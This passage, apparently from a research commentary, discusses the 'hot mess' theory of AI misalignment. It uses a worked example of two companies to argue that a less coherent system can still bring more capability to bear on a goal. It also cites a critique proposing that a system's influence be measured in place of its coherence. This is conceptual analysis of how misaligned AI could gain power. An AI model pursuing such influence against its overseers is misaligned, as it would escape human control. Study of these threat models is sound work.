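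An organization can also become more powerful as it becomes less coherent. Suppose a small company has 10 units of capability and devotes half of them to a consistent goal, while a large one has 30 units and devotes a third. The large company is less coherent, but it devotes 10 units to its goal while the small one devotes only 5. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges this possibility and suggests measuring it directly. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub finds the survey neat but too weak to support its conclusions, and thinks we should ask how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is.
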